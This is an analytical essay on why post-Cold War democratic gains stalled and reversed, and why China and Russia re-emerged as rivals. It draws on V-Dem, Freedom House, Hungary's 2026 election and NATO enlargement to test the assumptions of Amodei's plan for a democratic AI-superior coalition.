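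If Boix is right, a democratic lead would help most in countries that were already growing. That fits Amodei's argument fairly well, since he expects AI to reduce poverty. But for income to have a strong effect, every great power would have to be a democracy, or at least the autocratic ones would have to stop competing for allies. If democracies had a strong lead but China still backed friendly governments abroad, the world would be in the third row of the table, where income had a much weaker effect.

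### What happened after coups

The clearest evidence that Western influence had an effect in the 1990s comes from what soldiers did after seizing power. Hein Goemans and Nikolay Marinov collected data on successful coups around the world and checked whether a competitive election followed within five years. An election counted only if the law allowed opposition parties and the leader's own office was at stake.

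Most coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while most later ones led to elections, according to Marinov and Goemans's *Coups and Democracy* (2013). An early draft, *Electoral Reversals* (2011), counted 167 coups from 1960 to 1990 and found that an election followed only 25 percent of them. It counted 43 coups from 1991 to 2004, and an election followed 74 percent. A later version changed the 74 percent to two-thirds, according to a 2012 post, also titled *Coups and Democracy*, on the political science blog The Monkey Cage.

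They think the explanation is foreign aid. During the Cold War, a new military ruler could usually find a patron on one side or the other. After 1991, Soviet aid was gone and Western donors began to insist on elections. In 1997, American law began requiring the president to suspend foreign aid after a coup. If this changed soldiers' behavior, then after 1991, but not before, the countries most dependent on Western aid should have been the quickest to hold elections after a coup.

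Marinov and Goemans found that before 1991, aid had no consistent relationship with elections after coups. Between 1991 and 2001, a country that received little aid had about a 12 percent chance of holding a competitive election in any given year after a coup, compared with about 30 percent for a country highly dependent on aid. Donors also carried out their threat to cut aid, which fell by an average of 20 percent after coups in this period but had not changed after coups before 1991. When Major Daouda Malam Wanke's presidential guard overthrew the leader of Niger in 1999, aid covered some 80 percent of the government's operating budget. Wanke promised the European Union early elections and asked for aid at almost the same time.

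The policy may also have prevented some coups. Goemans (2014) explains in *A coup for democracy?* that seizing power is less attractive to an officer who will soon have to face the voters. Someone more popular than the current ruler may still try, but an extremist has little to gain. The number of coups fell after 1992, though Marinov and Goemans acknowledge that richer economies and more professional armies probably contributed.

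It's hard to think of a domestic explanation for this pattern, because aid dependence started to matter only when the donors changed their policy. But the elections were a modest achievement, since a competitive election is, as Marinov and Goemans say, only a step toward democracy. The donors' policy also worked only on governments that needed aid and couldn't get the money elsewhere. Marinov and Goemans ended their analysis in 2001 partly to keep China's growing role in poorer countries from affecting the results.

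### How the European Union used membership

The largest Western offer of the 1990s was membership in the European Union. Political scientists use the term conditionality for bargains like this, in which a government gets aid, trade or membership only if it reforms. The EU offer is the period's closest parallel to the carrot in Amodei's plan, but Europeans ran it and the United States had a secondary role, mainly through NATO.

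The EU set out its conditions for new members at a summit in Copenhagen in 1993. A country needed stable institutions that guaranteed democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needed a market economy able to cope with competition inside the EU, and it had to adopt nearly 80,000 pages of existing EU law. In return, its companies could sell freely across the richest market in the region, its farmers and poorer districts would receive subsidies, and its government would get a vote on future EU laws. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

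Milada Vachudova, an American political scientist, compared six of the applicants in her book *Europe Undivided* (2005). Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic became liberal democracies early, mainly because strong opponents of communism took over in 1989 and 1990, before the EU had made much use of its influence. In Romania, Bulgaria and Slovakia, former communists or nationalists won the first elections and kept much of the old power. For several years, the attraction of the EU did little to change how they governed. The EU's influence grew after about 1995, when officials in Brussels began to examine each applicant and publish their judgments.

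Slovakia changed course most sharply. Vladimír Mečiar, prime minister for most of the period from 1992 to 1998, packed state agencies with his supporters, and his party's majority expelled a member from parliament for leaving the party. Investigators suspected the intelligence service of kidnapping the president's son. In 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that Slovakia was the only one of the ten formerly communist applicants to fail the political conditions for membership, and EU leaders left it out of the first round of membership talks. The opposition campaigned on that failure and won enough seats in the 1998 election to form a government without Mečiar. Slovakia then caught up and joined the EU with most of the others.

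The offer of membership gave Slovak voters a reason to replace Mečiar, though it did not persuade him to govern differently. It worked because elections were still free enough for him to lose. A ruler who can't lose an election has much less to fear from turning down such an offer.

In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier concluded from case studies in many countries and policy areas that incentives best explained why applicants adopted EU rules. In their model, a government complies when the reward is worth more than what it gives up at home. Compliance is more likely when the demands are clear and the reward is large and arrives soon. The government must also believe that it will get the reward if it complies and not otherwise.

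Further east, most of these conditions were missing. The EU signed partnership agreements with Russia, Ukraine, Moldova and Belarus in the mid-1990s, but it offered none of them membership, and trade talks were a weaker incentive to reform. Some of their rulers also had more to lose from reform. Alexander Lukashenko, who won the presidency of Belarus in 1994, replaced the elected parliament with a compliant one in 1996. He could have lost his job in fair elections, and he could turn to Russia for cheap energy and political support.

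The depth of the changes in the countries that joined is harder to judge. Levitz and Pop-Eleches, in *Why No Backsliding?*, studied the new members soon after they entered and found at most a slowdown in reform, even though the EU could no longer threaten to keep them out. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, who were more doubtful, had warned that governments often adopted the rules superficially and might stop applying them once the pressure ended, as Hungary's government later did.

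### The case for domestic causes

Many scholars think this gives foreigners too much credit. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined democratization since 1800 and concluded that in about two-thirds of cases, autocrats lost power because they blundered while trying to keep it. Argentina's generals started a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982 and lost it. Augusto Pinochet called a referendum on his rule in Chile in 1988, expecting to win, and Gorbachev began limited reforms that he couldn't control. None of these men meant to give up power, and no foreign government had made them take these risks.

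Domestic conditions also explain a lot about which countries became democracies. The fifteen states that came out of the Soviet Union all went through its collapse at the same time. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania soon had working democracies, while most of Central Asia kept its communist leaders under new titles. The main differences were how strong the democrats were compared with the old officials and how close each country was to Western Europe. Foreign pressure can't be the main reason for such large differences, though the EU did later reward the Baltic countries.

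But domestic causes explain the timing less well. Autocrats make mistakes in every decade, and it would be a strange coincidence if so many had made fatal ones between 1989 and 1994. Michael McFaul, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *The Missing Variable* that earlier theories of democratization left out the international system. Most plausibly, world politics largely determined when autocracies became vulnerable, while domestic conditions largely determined which of them fell and what replaced them.

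The governments that replaced them had often learned to hold elections without much risk of losing. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who named this "competitive authoritarianism," identified 35 such regimes that existed in the early 1990s. Their rulers allowed opposition parties to compete but harassed them, used public money for their own campaigns and controlled most of the news.

In November 1991, for example, Western donors suspended new aid to Kenya, and within weeks President Daniel arap Moi legalized opposition parties, which he had resisted for years. He then won the December 1992 election with little more than a third of the vote, against a divided opposition and with the state's resources behind him. The donors resumed aid the following year, and Moi remained president until 2002.

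## Why did the democratic gains stall and reverse?

Democracy stopped spreading in the 2000s, when the United States was still far stronger than any other country, and has since declined. In most of the countries where it declined, elected leaders took control of the courts and news media, or the army overthrew a civilian government. Foreign democracies could do less about this than in the 1990s.

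### What was lost and what was kept

*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. The number of democracies peaked at 95 in 2016. The 2025 total is still about the same as in 2000 and well above the 1989 total, which was somewhere between 44, the number in 1986, and the 60-odd of 1991.

The losses look much larger when measured by population than by number of countries. The first four rows below are V-Dem's figures. The last two come from Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) and its accompanying press release, *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025*.

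| Measure | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Countries becoming less democratic | 12 | 44 |
| Share of people living in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share of people living in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |
| Countries rated Not Free | 45 | 59 |
| Share of people living in Free countries | 46% | 21% |

India accounts for most of the drop in the share of the world's people living in democracies. It has about 18 percent of the world's population, Freedom House downgraded it from Free to Partly Free in 2020, and V-Dem now rates it an electoral autocracy. The share living in liberal democracies also fell sharply in 2025, when V-Dem stopped counting the United States as one.

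V-Dem scores each country's level of democracy from 0 to 1. The average with every country weighted equally has fallen by a tenth since 2012 and is back to its 1995 level. Weighted by population, the average is back to its 1978 level. Weighted by the size of each country's economy, it has fallen by more than a third since 2000 to its lowest level in over 50 years, partly because China grew rich without becoming a democracy. This last figure matters a lot for Amodei's argument, because his plan depends on how much of the world's power democracies hold.

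The date of the turning point depends on the measure. Freedom House has found more countries declining than improving in every year since 2006; in 2025, 54 declined and 35 improved. In V-Dem's data, countries moving away from democracy have outnumbered those moving toward it since about 2012.

Most established democracies survived. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free. Countries then rated Partly Free did much worse. Nineteen of them are now Not Free and only nine are Free, although many people in the early 2000s expected half-reformed governments to complete their reforms. The surviving democracies have also become less liberal on average. V-Dem counted 45 liberal democracies in 2009 and 31 in 2025, while the number of merely electoral democracies rose.

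### Is the decline real?

Both organizations rely on experts' judgment, so their scores could fall because the experts have become gloomier or stricter, even if the countries they rate have not changed. In 2024 the American political scientists Little and Meng raised this possibility in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* and looked for facts that take little judgment to record. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, media or civil liberties by an elected government. A leader who packs an election commission or takes over television stations usually does so to stay in office, so if backsliding were spreading, voters should be finding it harder to remove their rulers.

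Little and Meng found no such trend. Ruling parties lost elections about as often in 2020 as around 2000, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last constitutionally allowed term 234 times. In 60 of those cases the leader tried to stay on, and 34 succeeded, but such attempts did not become more common over time. More journalists were in jail than in 2000, but fewer had been murdered each year since about 2008. Little and Meng accept that some countries, including Hungary and Venezuela, have backslid.

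V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that if general gloom among experts explained the falling scores, scores should have fallen in nearly every country and on nearly every question. Instead, 32 countries clearly declined between 2012 and 2022, 11 clearly improved, and more than 100 showed no significant change. In the declining countries, ratings for censorship and the repression of civil society fell most often, and ratings for things like vote buying fell least. The researchers also checked whether experts had lowered their own earlier ratings. Fewer than 1.4 percent had changed any, and those who did showed no tendency toward pessimism.

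They also criticized the other side's numbers. Little and Meng had averaged 12 of their indicators into a summary index, and several of these set a very low bar. One rates competition for the legislature on a seven-point scale, and the bottom five points all describe places where the opposition has no seats, so a government could do a lot of damage without its score falling. The index also counts term limits as a good sign, although Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey while he was concentrating power.

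In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng replied that none of their critics had disputed their main finding, that elections had not become less competitive. They added that no one had directly tested for the bias they had in mind, a change in all experts' standards at the same time. They are right about the lack of a direct test, since an expert can leave old ratings unchanged and still judge this year's news more harshly. But a shift shared by all experts doesn't easily explain why scores fell in some countries and not in their neighbors.

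Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to combine the two methods in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* by using observable facts to predict experts' ratings. They reported backsliding, but Little and Meng point out that the drop was well within the margin of error and that the trend was almost identical to their own.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Levitsky and Way noted in *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* that V-Dem's own count had fallen only from 96 democracies in 2017 to 90 in 2022. They also objected that V-Dem's most alarming claims weight countries by population and so depend heavily on how it rates India. V-Dem answers that progress in a few small countries can't make up for a decline in a huge one, which seems fair if the question is how people live.

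Election results can show whether rulers still risk losing power, but they reveal little about whether courts are independent. Expert ratings cover courts and censorship, though it is somewhat uncertain how reliable the experts are. We can therefore be fairly confident that the number of democracies has fallen modestly. Civil liberties have probably also weakened in many countries where rulers can still lose power, but this is less certain. The election data stop in 2020, and V-Dem's count of democracies has dropped by a few more since Levitsky and Way wrote.

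### Why outside pressure stopped working

In their 2010 book *Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way tried to explain why Western pressure turned some half-democratic regimes into democracies but not others. They distinguished leverage, which is how vulnerable a government is to outside pressure, from linkage, which is how closely trade, travel, migration, education and organizations tie a country to the United States and the European Union. Leverage can force a poor government to hold an election, but the abuses that follow may be subtle, and foreigners are likely to notice them only where linkage is dense. Dense linkage also means that many people at home, such as exporters and officials who studied abroad, stand to lose if the West turns away. In the book, nearly all the densely linked regimes became democracies. Elsewhere, the result depended mostly on whether the state and ruling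 party were strong enough to keep the ruler in power.

This explains fairly well why reform stalled in places like Belarus and Cambodia, but it explains the reversals less well. Nicaragua has close ties to the United States, yet its Freedom House score has fallen by 49 points since 2005, the second-largest drop in the world. V-Dem now classifies Mexico as an autocracy, though only narrowly. Dense ties seem to have helped countries become democracies much more than they helped them stay democratic.

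Aid and sanctions also give outsiders less leverage than they once did. In 1999, Niger's coup leader promised early elections to keep European aid. When soldiers overthrew an elected government there in 2023, the EU suspended its support, but the junta turned to Russia for military help, announced that it was leaving the regional bloc that had imposed sanctions, and in 2025 dissolved every political party. Juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso behaved in much the same way. Mali, a democracy until 2012, has had the largest decline of any country since 2005.

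Russia and China have made it easier for autocrats to refuse Western demands. Alexander Lukashenko survived mass protests in Belarus in 2020 with loans and a promise of police reinforcements from Russia. Chinese lenders generally don't ask for political reform. Autocrats also copy one another's methods, including Russia's laws against foreign-funded civil society groups. But this support mostly explains how rulers stay in power. It doesn't explain why voters in Turkey, Venezuela and Hungary elected leaders who then weakened democracy, since neither Russia nor China put those leaders in office.

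Western governments have also cut foreign aid. The United States abruptly canceled most of its programs in 2025, and Britain announced a 40 percent reduction. These cuts may do a lot of harm, but they came too late to have caused a decline that had begun nearly 20 years earlier.

Most of the EU's pressure on countries to become more democratic ended when they joined. After that, the EU could suspend a country's voting rights only if all the other members agreed, and for years the governments of Poland and Hungary promised to protect each other. But the pressure eased at the same time for all eight formerly communist countries that joined in 2004, and V-Dem still rates seven of them as democracies, although it lists Slovakia and Slovenia among the countries where democracy has recently begun to decline. Losing the pressure made backsliding easier, but it doesn't by itself explain why some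 governments wanted to backslide.

### Iraq, the financial crisis and polarized voters

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 may have damaged democracy's reputation. The Bush administration increasingly justified the war as a way to bring democracy to the Middle East, and the occupation turned into years of violence. In 2006 Thomas Carothers, an American specialist on democracy aid, argued that the war had led people abroad to associate democracy promotion with regime change. That association gave rulers a better excuse to expel election monitors and foreign-funded groups. The timing fits, since the long decline in global freedom recorded by Freedom House also began in 2006. But it's hard to find a democracy that broke down because its citizens were disappointed by Iraq, so the war probably helped existing autocrats more than it created new ones.

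The decline began in 2006, so the financial crisis of 2008 can't have started it, though it may have deepened it. The crisis made the Western model look less competent, as Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, argued in a July 2014 speech. He called for an "illiberal state" and pointed to Singapore, China, India, Russia and Turkey as success stories. By then he had been dismantling checks on his power for four years, so he may have been justifying this more than explaining his motive. Latvia's economy shrank by about a fifth in the crisis, far more than Hungary's, yet Latvia is still a liberal democracy.

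Polarization better explains how elected leaders get away with weakening democracy. The political scientist Milan Svolik has argued that when supporters of rival parties dislike each other enough, many will tolerate their own side's attack on the courts rather than let the other side govern. Voters then fail to punish backsliding even if most of them value democracy. But leaders who benefit from polarization also work hard to create it, so it is partly a result of the backsliding it is meant to explain.

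Some of the reversal may need little explanation. Levitsky and Way point out that in the 1990s democracy reached countries such as Albania, Benin and Mali, which had almost none of the conditions that usually support it. By 2010, many democracies existed where one would expect them to fail, and few autocracies remained where one would expect democracy. Gunitsky's theory predicts such a rollback after every democratic wave. Economic development, however, has strongly protected democracy. The World Bank classed 53 countries that do not depend on oil as high-income, and in 2022 Freedom House rated all of them Free except Singapore and Hungary.

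### Hungary after 2004

Hungary joined the EU in May 2004. Freedom House gave it 93 points out of 100 in its ratings for 2005, the same as the United States. By 2025 its score had fallen to 65.

Hungary's politics were bitterly divided well before Orbán returned to power. In 2006 a leaked recording caught the Socialist prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, admitting to his party that they had lied about the economy. Two years later the financial crisis forced the country to take a rescue loan from the International Monetary Fund, and payments on many families' Swiss-franc mortgages rose sharply. In April 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote, which the electoral system turned into just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without the opposition's consent.

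In Hungary, Fidesz passed a new constitution in 2011. The party enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and chose the new ones. It also cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed about a tenth of them at once. The EU's highest court ruled in 2012 that this was age discrimination, but by then the government had filled many of the posts. Fidesz also redrew the electoral districts and changed how votes became seats. In 2014 its share of the vote fell to 45 percent, but it kept its two-thirds majority. Businessmen friendly to the party bought up newspapers and broadcasters, and in 2018 they handed more than 400 outlets to a single pro-government foundation. Opposition parties remained legal, and officials still counted the votes.

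For most of this time the EU kept paying Hungary subsidies, typically worth several percent of its national output a year. The European Parliament began the procedure for suspending Hungary's voting rights in 2018, but it never led to a suspension. In December 2022, under a new rule that tied the EU budget to the rule of law, governments suspended €6.3 billion, and the European Commission held back much more on other grounds. A year later, after Hungary had reformed its courts, the Commission released about €10 billion, one day before a summit at which other leaders needed Orbán not to veto membership talks with Ukraine.

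Hungarian voters removed Orbán on April 12, 2026. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53 percent of the vote to Fidesz's 38, according to OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026), an analysis by a Polish research institute. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) puts turnout at a record 79.5 percent. The electoral rules that had enlarged Orbán's victories also enlarged Tisza's, which took 141 of the 199 seats. Orbán conceded the same night.

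Magyar had been a Fidesz insider until he broke with the party in 2024 over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. His background probably made it easier for former Fidesz voters to switch to him, which polarization normally prevents. The economy had also been stagnant for years, and he promised to recover the EU money that Orbán's government had lost. His victory resembles Slovakia's 1998 election, when the opposition campaigned on the EU's judgment of the government and won. But in Hungary, the United States, the strongest member of the Western alliance, supported the incumbent. Reuters' *Hungary's Orban concedes landmark defeat to centre-right opposition* (2026) described the result as a setback for Orbán's allies in Russia and in Donald Trump's White House.

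The election is also relevant to the dispute about measurement. V-Dem rated Hungary an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, and less than four months later its ruler lost the election and left office. The experts had good reason to call the contest unfair, but Little and Meng were also right that unfair rules often fail to keep a ruler in power.

Winning the election was easier than repairing the institutions, because Orbán's appointees still held the presidency and the Constitutional Court. On July 13, Tisza used its two-thirds majority to pass a constitutional amendment allowing parliament to remove President Tamás Sulyok. The Austrian newspaper Kurier reported in *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn* (2026) that Magyar threatened to impeach Sulyok if he refused to sign it. The same package set age limits for constitutional judges and limited how long people can serve in parliament, according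 to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) considered the dismissal of Sulyok and of Péter Polt, the head of the Constitutional Court, dangerous but necessary.

The danger is clear because Orbán also used a two-thirds majority and an age limit to remove judges. But Poland's pro-EU government, which took office in 2023 without such a majority, has struggled to restore the courts because it can't override the president's vetoes. V-Dem finds that 10 of the 18 countries now becoming more democratic are recovering from an earlier decline, so backsliding is often reversible. Whether Hungary's recovery lasts will depend a good deal on how much power Magyar is willing to give up.

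### What military superiority could have prevented

The democratic gains began to reverse when no rival was close to matching American military power, which is the kind of superiority that Amodei's plan is meant to achieve.

Superiority can help where the threat is another country's army. War has caused some of the largest declines since 2005, including Ukraine's, and NATO membership has probably protected the Baltic democracies from Russia. Coups are harder to prevent this way. When Niger's soldiers seized power in 2023, about 1,000 American and 1,500 French troops were stationed in the country, mainly to fight jihadists, and they did not stop the coup.

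A dominant power can also remove a ruler, as American forces did with Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in early 2026, but that does not ensure that a democracy will follow. V-Dem rates Iraq an electoral autocracy and Afghanistan a closed one, more than two decades after the United States invaded both. American superiority may even have done harm in Iraq, because a weaker United States would have been less likely to start the war.

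Military strength was useless against Orbán because Hungary was an ally, and no other member would threaten it with force over the retirement age of judges. The other EU members could withhold money, but they didn't do so on a large scale until 12 years after he took office. If AI delivers what Amodei expects, his coalition would have something more valuable to withhold. But his plan focuses on the standards for joining. Hungary met the EU's standards in 2004, so the coalition would also need a way to cut off a member that later stopped meeting its standards, and members willing to use it.

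## Why did China and Russia return as rivals?

China returned as a rival mainly because its economy grew much faster than America's, though worry about American power shaped the kind of armed forces it built. Russia never caught up economically. People still disagree about whether NATO's expansion turned Russia against the West or whether its rulers would have done so anyway.

Layne had expected American dominance to end through both uneven growth and balancing, in which other countries arm or form alliances against the leader. The two usually happen at once, but they call for nearly opposite policies. A leader that behaves less threateningly may discourage balancing, but its rivals will keep growing. If it tries to slow their growth, for example by withholding technology, it gives them a reason to balance.

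### China's growth and its new armed forces

China's boom started well before American dominance. Deng Xiaoping began opening the economy in 1978, and output then grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades. The United States mostly helped. It bought Chinese exports, let its companies build factories in China, and supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001.

Military spending followed the economy. These are SIPRI's estimates in billions of dollars, rounded and not adjusted for inflation:

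| Country | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 320 | 740 | 780 | 954 |
| China | 22 | 105 | 260 | 336 |
| Russia | 9 | 59 | 62 | 190 |

China spent about 15 times as much on its armed forces in 2025 as in 2000, but military spending stayed a little under 2 percent of national output for nearly all of that time. The Soviet Union spent more than 10 percent throughout the Cold War. Most of China's increase therefore came from economic growth, and the government didn't have to make the military a higher priority.

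The Gulf War helps explain what China bought for its military, which growth doesn't. In March 1991, days after the war ended, the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, told the whole army to study it. That June, Jiang Zemin, the party leader, admitted that China's weapons lagged far behind. In January 1993 he announced a new strategy under which China, which had long prepared mainly to repel an invasion, would prepare for short, high-technology wars near its borders, especially to stop Taiwan from becoming formally independent.

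Taylor Fravel argues in *Active Defense* that China makes major changes of this kind when the way wars are fought has shifted and the Communist Party is united. The Gulf War met the first condition, but the party had been divided since the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the generals had to wait until its leaders agreed again in late 1992. Chinese leaders thought at the time that their country's surroundings were safer than ever. The new strategy therefore began more as an attempt to copy the world's most successful army than as a response to danger from it.

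Two crises made the United States look more like an enemy. In June 1995 the American government let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit Cornell University, where he had studied. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan that summer and again in March 1996, shortly before the island's first direct presidential election. President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups, which China had no good way to threaten, and Lee won easily. China then bought Russian destroyers armed with missiles designed to sink carriers, and later developed a ballistic missile that could hit ships at sea. Hardly any other country had significant carriers, so this is an unusually clear case of balancing against the United States.

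On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologized and blamed a targeting error, an explanation few people in China believed. The war also alarmed Chinese leaders because NATO was attacking a state over its treatment of people in one of its own provinces, without the Security Council's permission, and they could imagine similar arguments about Tibet or Taiwan. They put more money and urgency into advanced weapons.

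By 2025, China had three aircraft carriers and more warships than any other country, though many of them were small. The Pentagon estimated that China had over 600 nuclear warheads, up from a little over 200 in 2020. China had also built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea.

Still, American dominance may not have caused much of this. As Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) point out in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, China had wanted a stronger position over Taiwan since 1949, long before the United States was the only superpower. China also became more assertive after about 2008, when the financial crisis had weakened the United States and given China less reason to fear it. Growth seems to have given China the means to pursue an old ambition, and American power mattered because it was an obstacle to that ambition.

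### Russia's turn from partner to enemy

Boris Yeltsin's government wanted Russia to join the West. The United States helped pay to dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, Russian soldiers served alongside NATO's in Bosnia from 1996, and the leading industrial democracies admitted Russia to their annual summits. Russia was also very weak. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, its military power between 1992 and 1998 probably fell more steeply than that of any other major state in peacetime.

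Meanwhile, the countries that had escaped Soviet control were asking to join NATO. In February 1990, during talks on German unification, Secretary of State James Baker had suggested to Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch" to the east. The treaty that settled Germany's future contained no such promise about other countries. Russian leaders have described NATO's later expansion as a betrayal, while American officials have generally replied that Baker's suggestion never became an agreement.

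Yeltsin warned in December 1994 that Europe risked a "cold peace." The Clinton administration went ahead with expanding NATO but tried to ease Russia's objections with a 1997 agreement that gave it regular consultations with the alliance and no veto. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined on March 12, 1999. Twelve days later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, which had not attacked any of its members. NATO had told Russia for years that the alliance was purely defensive.

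Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000, cooperated with the United States at first, particularly after the attacks of September 11. Seven more countries joined NATO in 2004, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had been part of the Soviet Union. Russia objected but did little. As late as 2005, the political scientist T.V. Paul wrote in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* that NATO's expansion had not drawn a strong reaction from Russia.

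That changed as Russia recovered. The price of oil rose from less than $15 a barrel in 1998 to briefly more than $140 in 2008, and Russia's military budget grew about sixfold in the decade after 2000. At a security conference in Munich in February 2007, Putin criticized the idea of a world with "one master, one sovereign" and called NATO's expansion a serious provocation. In April 2008, NATO leaders declared that Ukraine and Georgia "will become members," but they set no date and offered no protection in the meantime because Germany and France objected. That August, after Georgian troops attacked the breakaway region of South Ossetia, Russia invaded Georgia and defeated it in five days.

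In February 2014, mass protests drove out Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, who had given in to Russian pressure and backed away from an agreement with the European Union. Russia seized Crimea and then supported a separatist war in eastern Ukraine. On February 24, 2022, it invaded Ukraine from several directions and tried to take Kyiv.

### Was NATO enlargement to blame?

George Kennan, the American diplomat who first proposed containing the Soviet Union, wrote in 1997 that expanding NATO would be "the most fateful error of American policy" since the Cold War. He thought it would strengthen Russian nationalists and turn Russia's foreign policy against the West. In 2014 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that the United States and its allies bore most of the responsibility for the crisis in Ukraine. He thought that great powers don't tolerate a rival's alliance on their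 borders, and that the United States would never accept a Chinese alliance with Canada or Mexico.

There is good evidence that the resentment was real and was shared well beyond Putin. Yeltsin and most Russian liberals also opposed NATO enlargement. William Burns, then the US ambassador in Moscow, warned Washington in 2008 that Ukrainian membership was the "brightest of all redlines" for the Russian elite. In December 2021, with troops massed near Ukraine, Russia demanded a written guarantee that the country would never join.

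Other scholars and diplomats place most of the blame on Russia. Ukraine was legally neutral when Russia seized Crimea, and few Ukrainians then wanted to join NATO. The dispute that brought down Yanukovych was about the European Union. Michael McFaul, who was American ambassador to Russia from 2012 to 2014, thinks Putin mainly feared democracy. Popular uprisings had removed rulers in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004, and large crowds protested against Putin in 2011 and 2012. A successful democracy next door might have encouraged Russians to demand the same.

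Putin has also made imperial arguments that have little to do with NATO. In a July 2021 essay he called Russians and Ukrainians one people, and in June 2022 he compared himself to Peter the Great, who he said had taken back Russian land. Reuters reported in September 2022 that Putin's envoy had worked out a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO around the time of the invasion, and that Putin rejected it. The Kremlin denied this. When Finland joined in 2023 and roughly doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, Putin responded mildly, though by then much of his army was occupied in Ukraine.

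NATO enlargement probably explains why so many Russians lost trust in the West, but it does much less to explain why Russia tried to capture Kyiv and annexed four more Ukrainian regions. Enlargement also had benefits that its critics tend to overlook, since Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine but none of the countries that joined. NATO's 2008 declaration that Georgia and Ukraine would become members is hard to defend whether or not enlargement was wise, because it alarmed Russia without protecting either country.

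Amodei's coalition would also keep admitting countries until its adversaries were isolated. If enlargement made Russia a rival again, a growing coalition could provoke the resistance it was supposed to overcome. Isolation may not work if the cause was Putin's rule, because it did not make him settle. When Western sanctions cut Russia off from much of its trade in 2022, it sold its oil to China and India.

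### When a dominant power can avoid making rivals

Nuno Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, thought a dominant power could keep its military lead for a long time if it gave the strongest other states no reason to challenge it. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2013), a summary of his book of the same name, he argued that nuclear weapons made this possible.

Monteiro's theory divides the other states by whether they could defend themselves against the leader. Major powers have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out war, and minor powers do not. In practice, the major powers today are the ones with nuclear weapons. This makes North Korea a major power and Japan a minor one, which Monteiro admitted was awkward.

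According to the theory, a minor power that defies the leader risks war with it. During the Cold War, a small country in a quarrel with Washington could often turn to Moscow for protection. After 1991 it was on its own and had good reason to seek nuclear weapons in secret. The United States, suspecting this, had reason to attack before the weapons were ready. Neither side could reassure the other, which political scientists call a commitment problem. The minor power can't credibly promise never to build a bomb, and the stronger state can't credibly promise never to take advantage of its strength.

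According to Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*, the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those 22 years made up less than a tenth of the country's history but more than a quarter of its time at war. The fighting in Afghanistan lasted until 2021, which brings the total to 23 of 32 years by the same method.

The count is of years, not deaths, so an 11-week air campaign over Kosovo counts much like a year in Vietnam. It also can't show that dominance caused the wars, a problem Michael Beckley of Tufts University raised in a 2015 discussion of the book, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues). Both superpowers had often fought minor powers during the Cold War, and he noted that no country had started a new nuclear weapons program since 1991. A dominant power is freer to attack small countries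 but also has less reason to care what they do. Still, Monteiro's numbers are hard to reconcile with the hope that a world with one great power would be peaceful.

Monteiro was more optimistic about major powers. He argued that a rising state with secure nuclear weapons is already safe from conquest. If the leading state also lets its economy grow and doesn't try to change the military situation in its region, the rising state has no security reason to build forces that can fight worldwide. But if the leading state tries to hold back its economy or gain ground in its neighborhood, the rising state's long-term safety comes into doubt, and it will arm. Monteiro said his theory therefore implied that Russia would oppose NATO's expansion. He thought the United States had accommodated China's growth, and in 2013 he thought it would most likely keep doing so for decades.

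The United States put tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods in 2018, and in October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. In Monteiro's terms this was a move toward containment, and his theory predicts that China would respond by stepping up its military buildup.

China was already arming quickly while the United States was still accommodating it. Beckley pointed out in 2015 that China's defense budget had risen by 170 percent in a decade. The budget was still only about 2 percent of output, but he didn't find that reassuring, because the United States had spent 1 percent when it pushed other great powers out of the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century. The American policy that Monteiro called defensive also protected arrangements that China wanted to overturn, above all Taiwan's separate government. Beckley added that a small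 war may look safe if nuclear weapons make a large one unthinkable.

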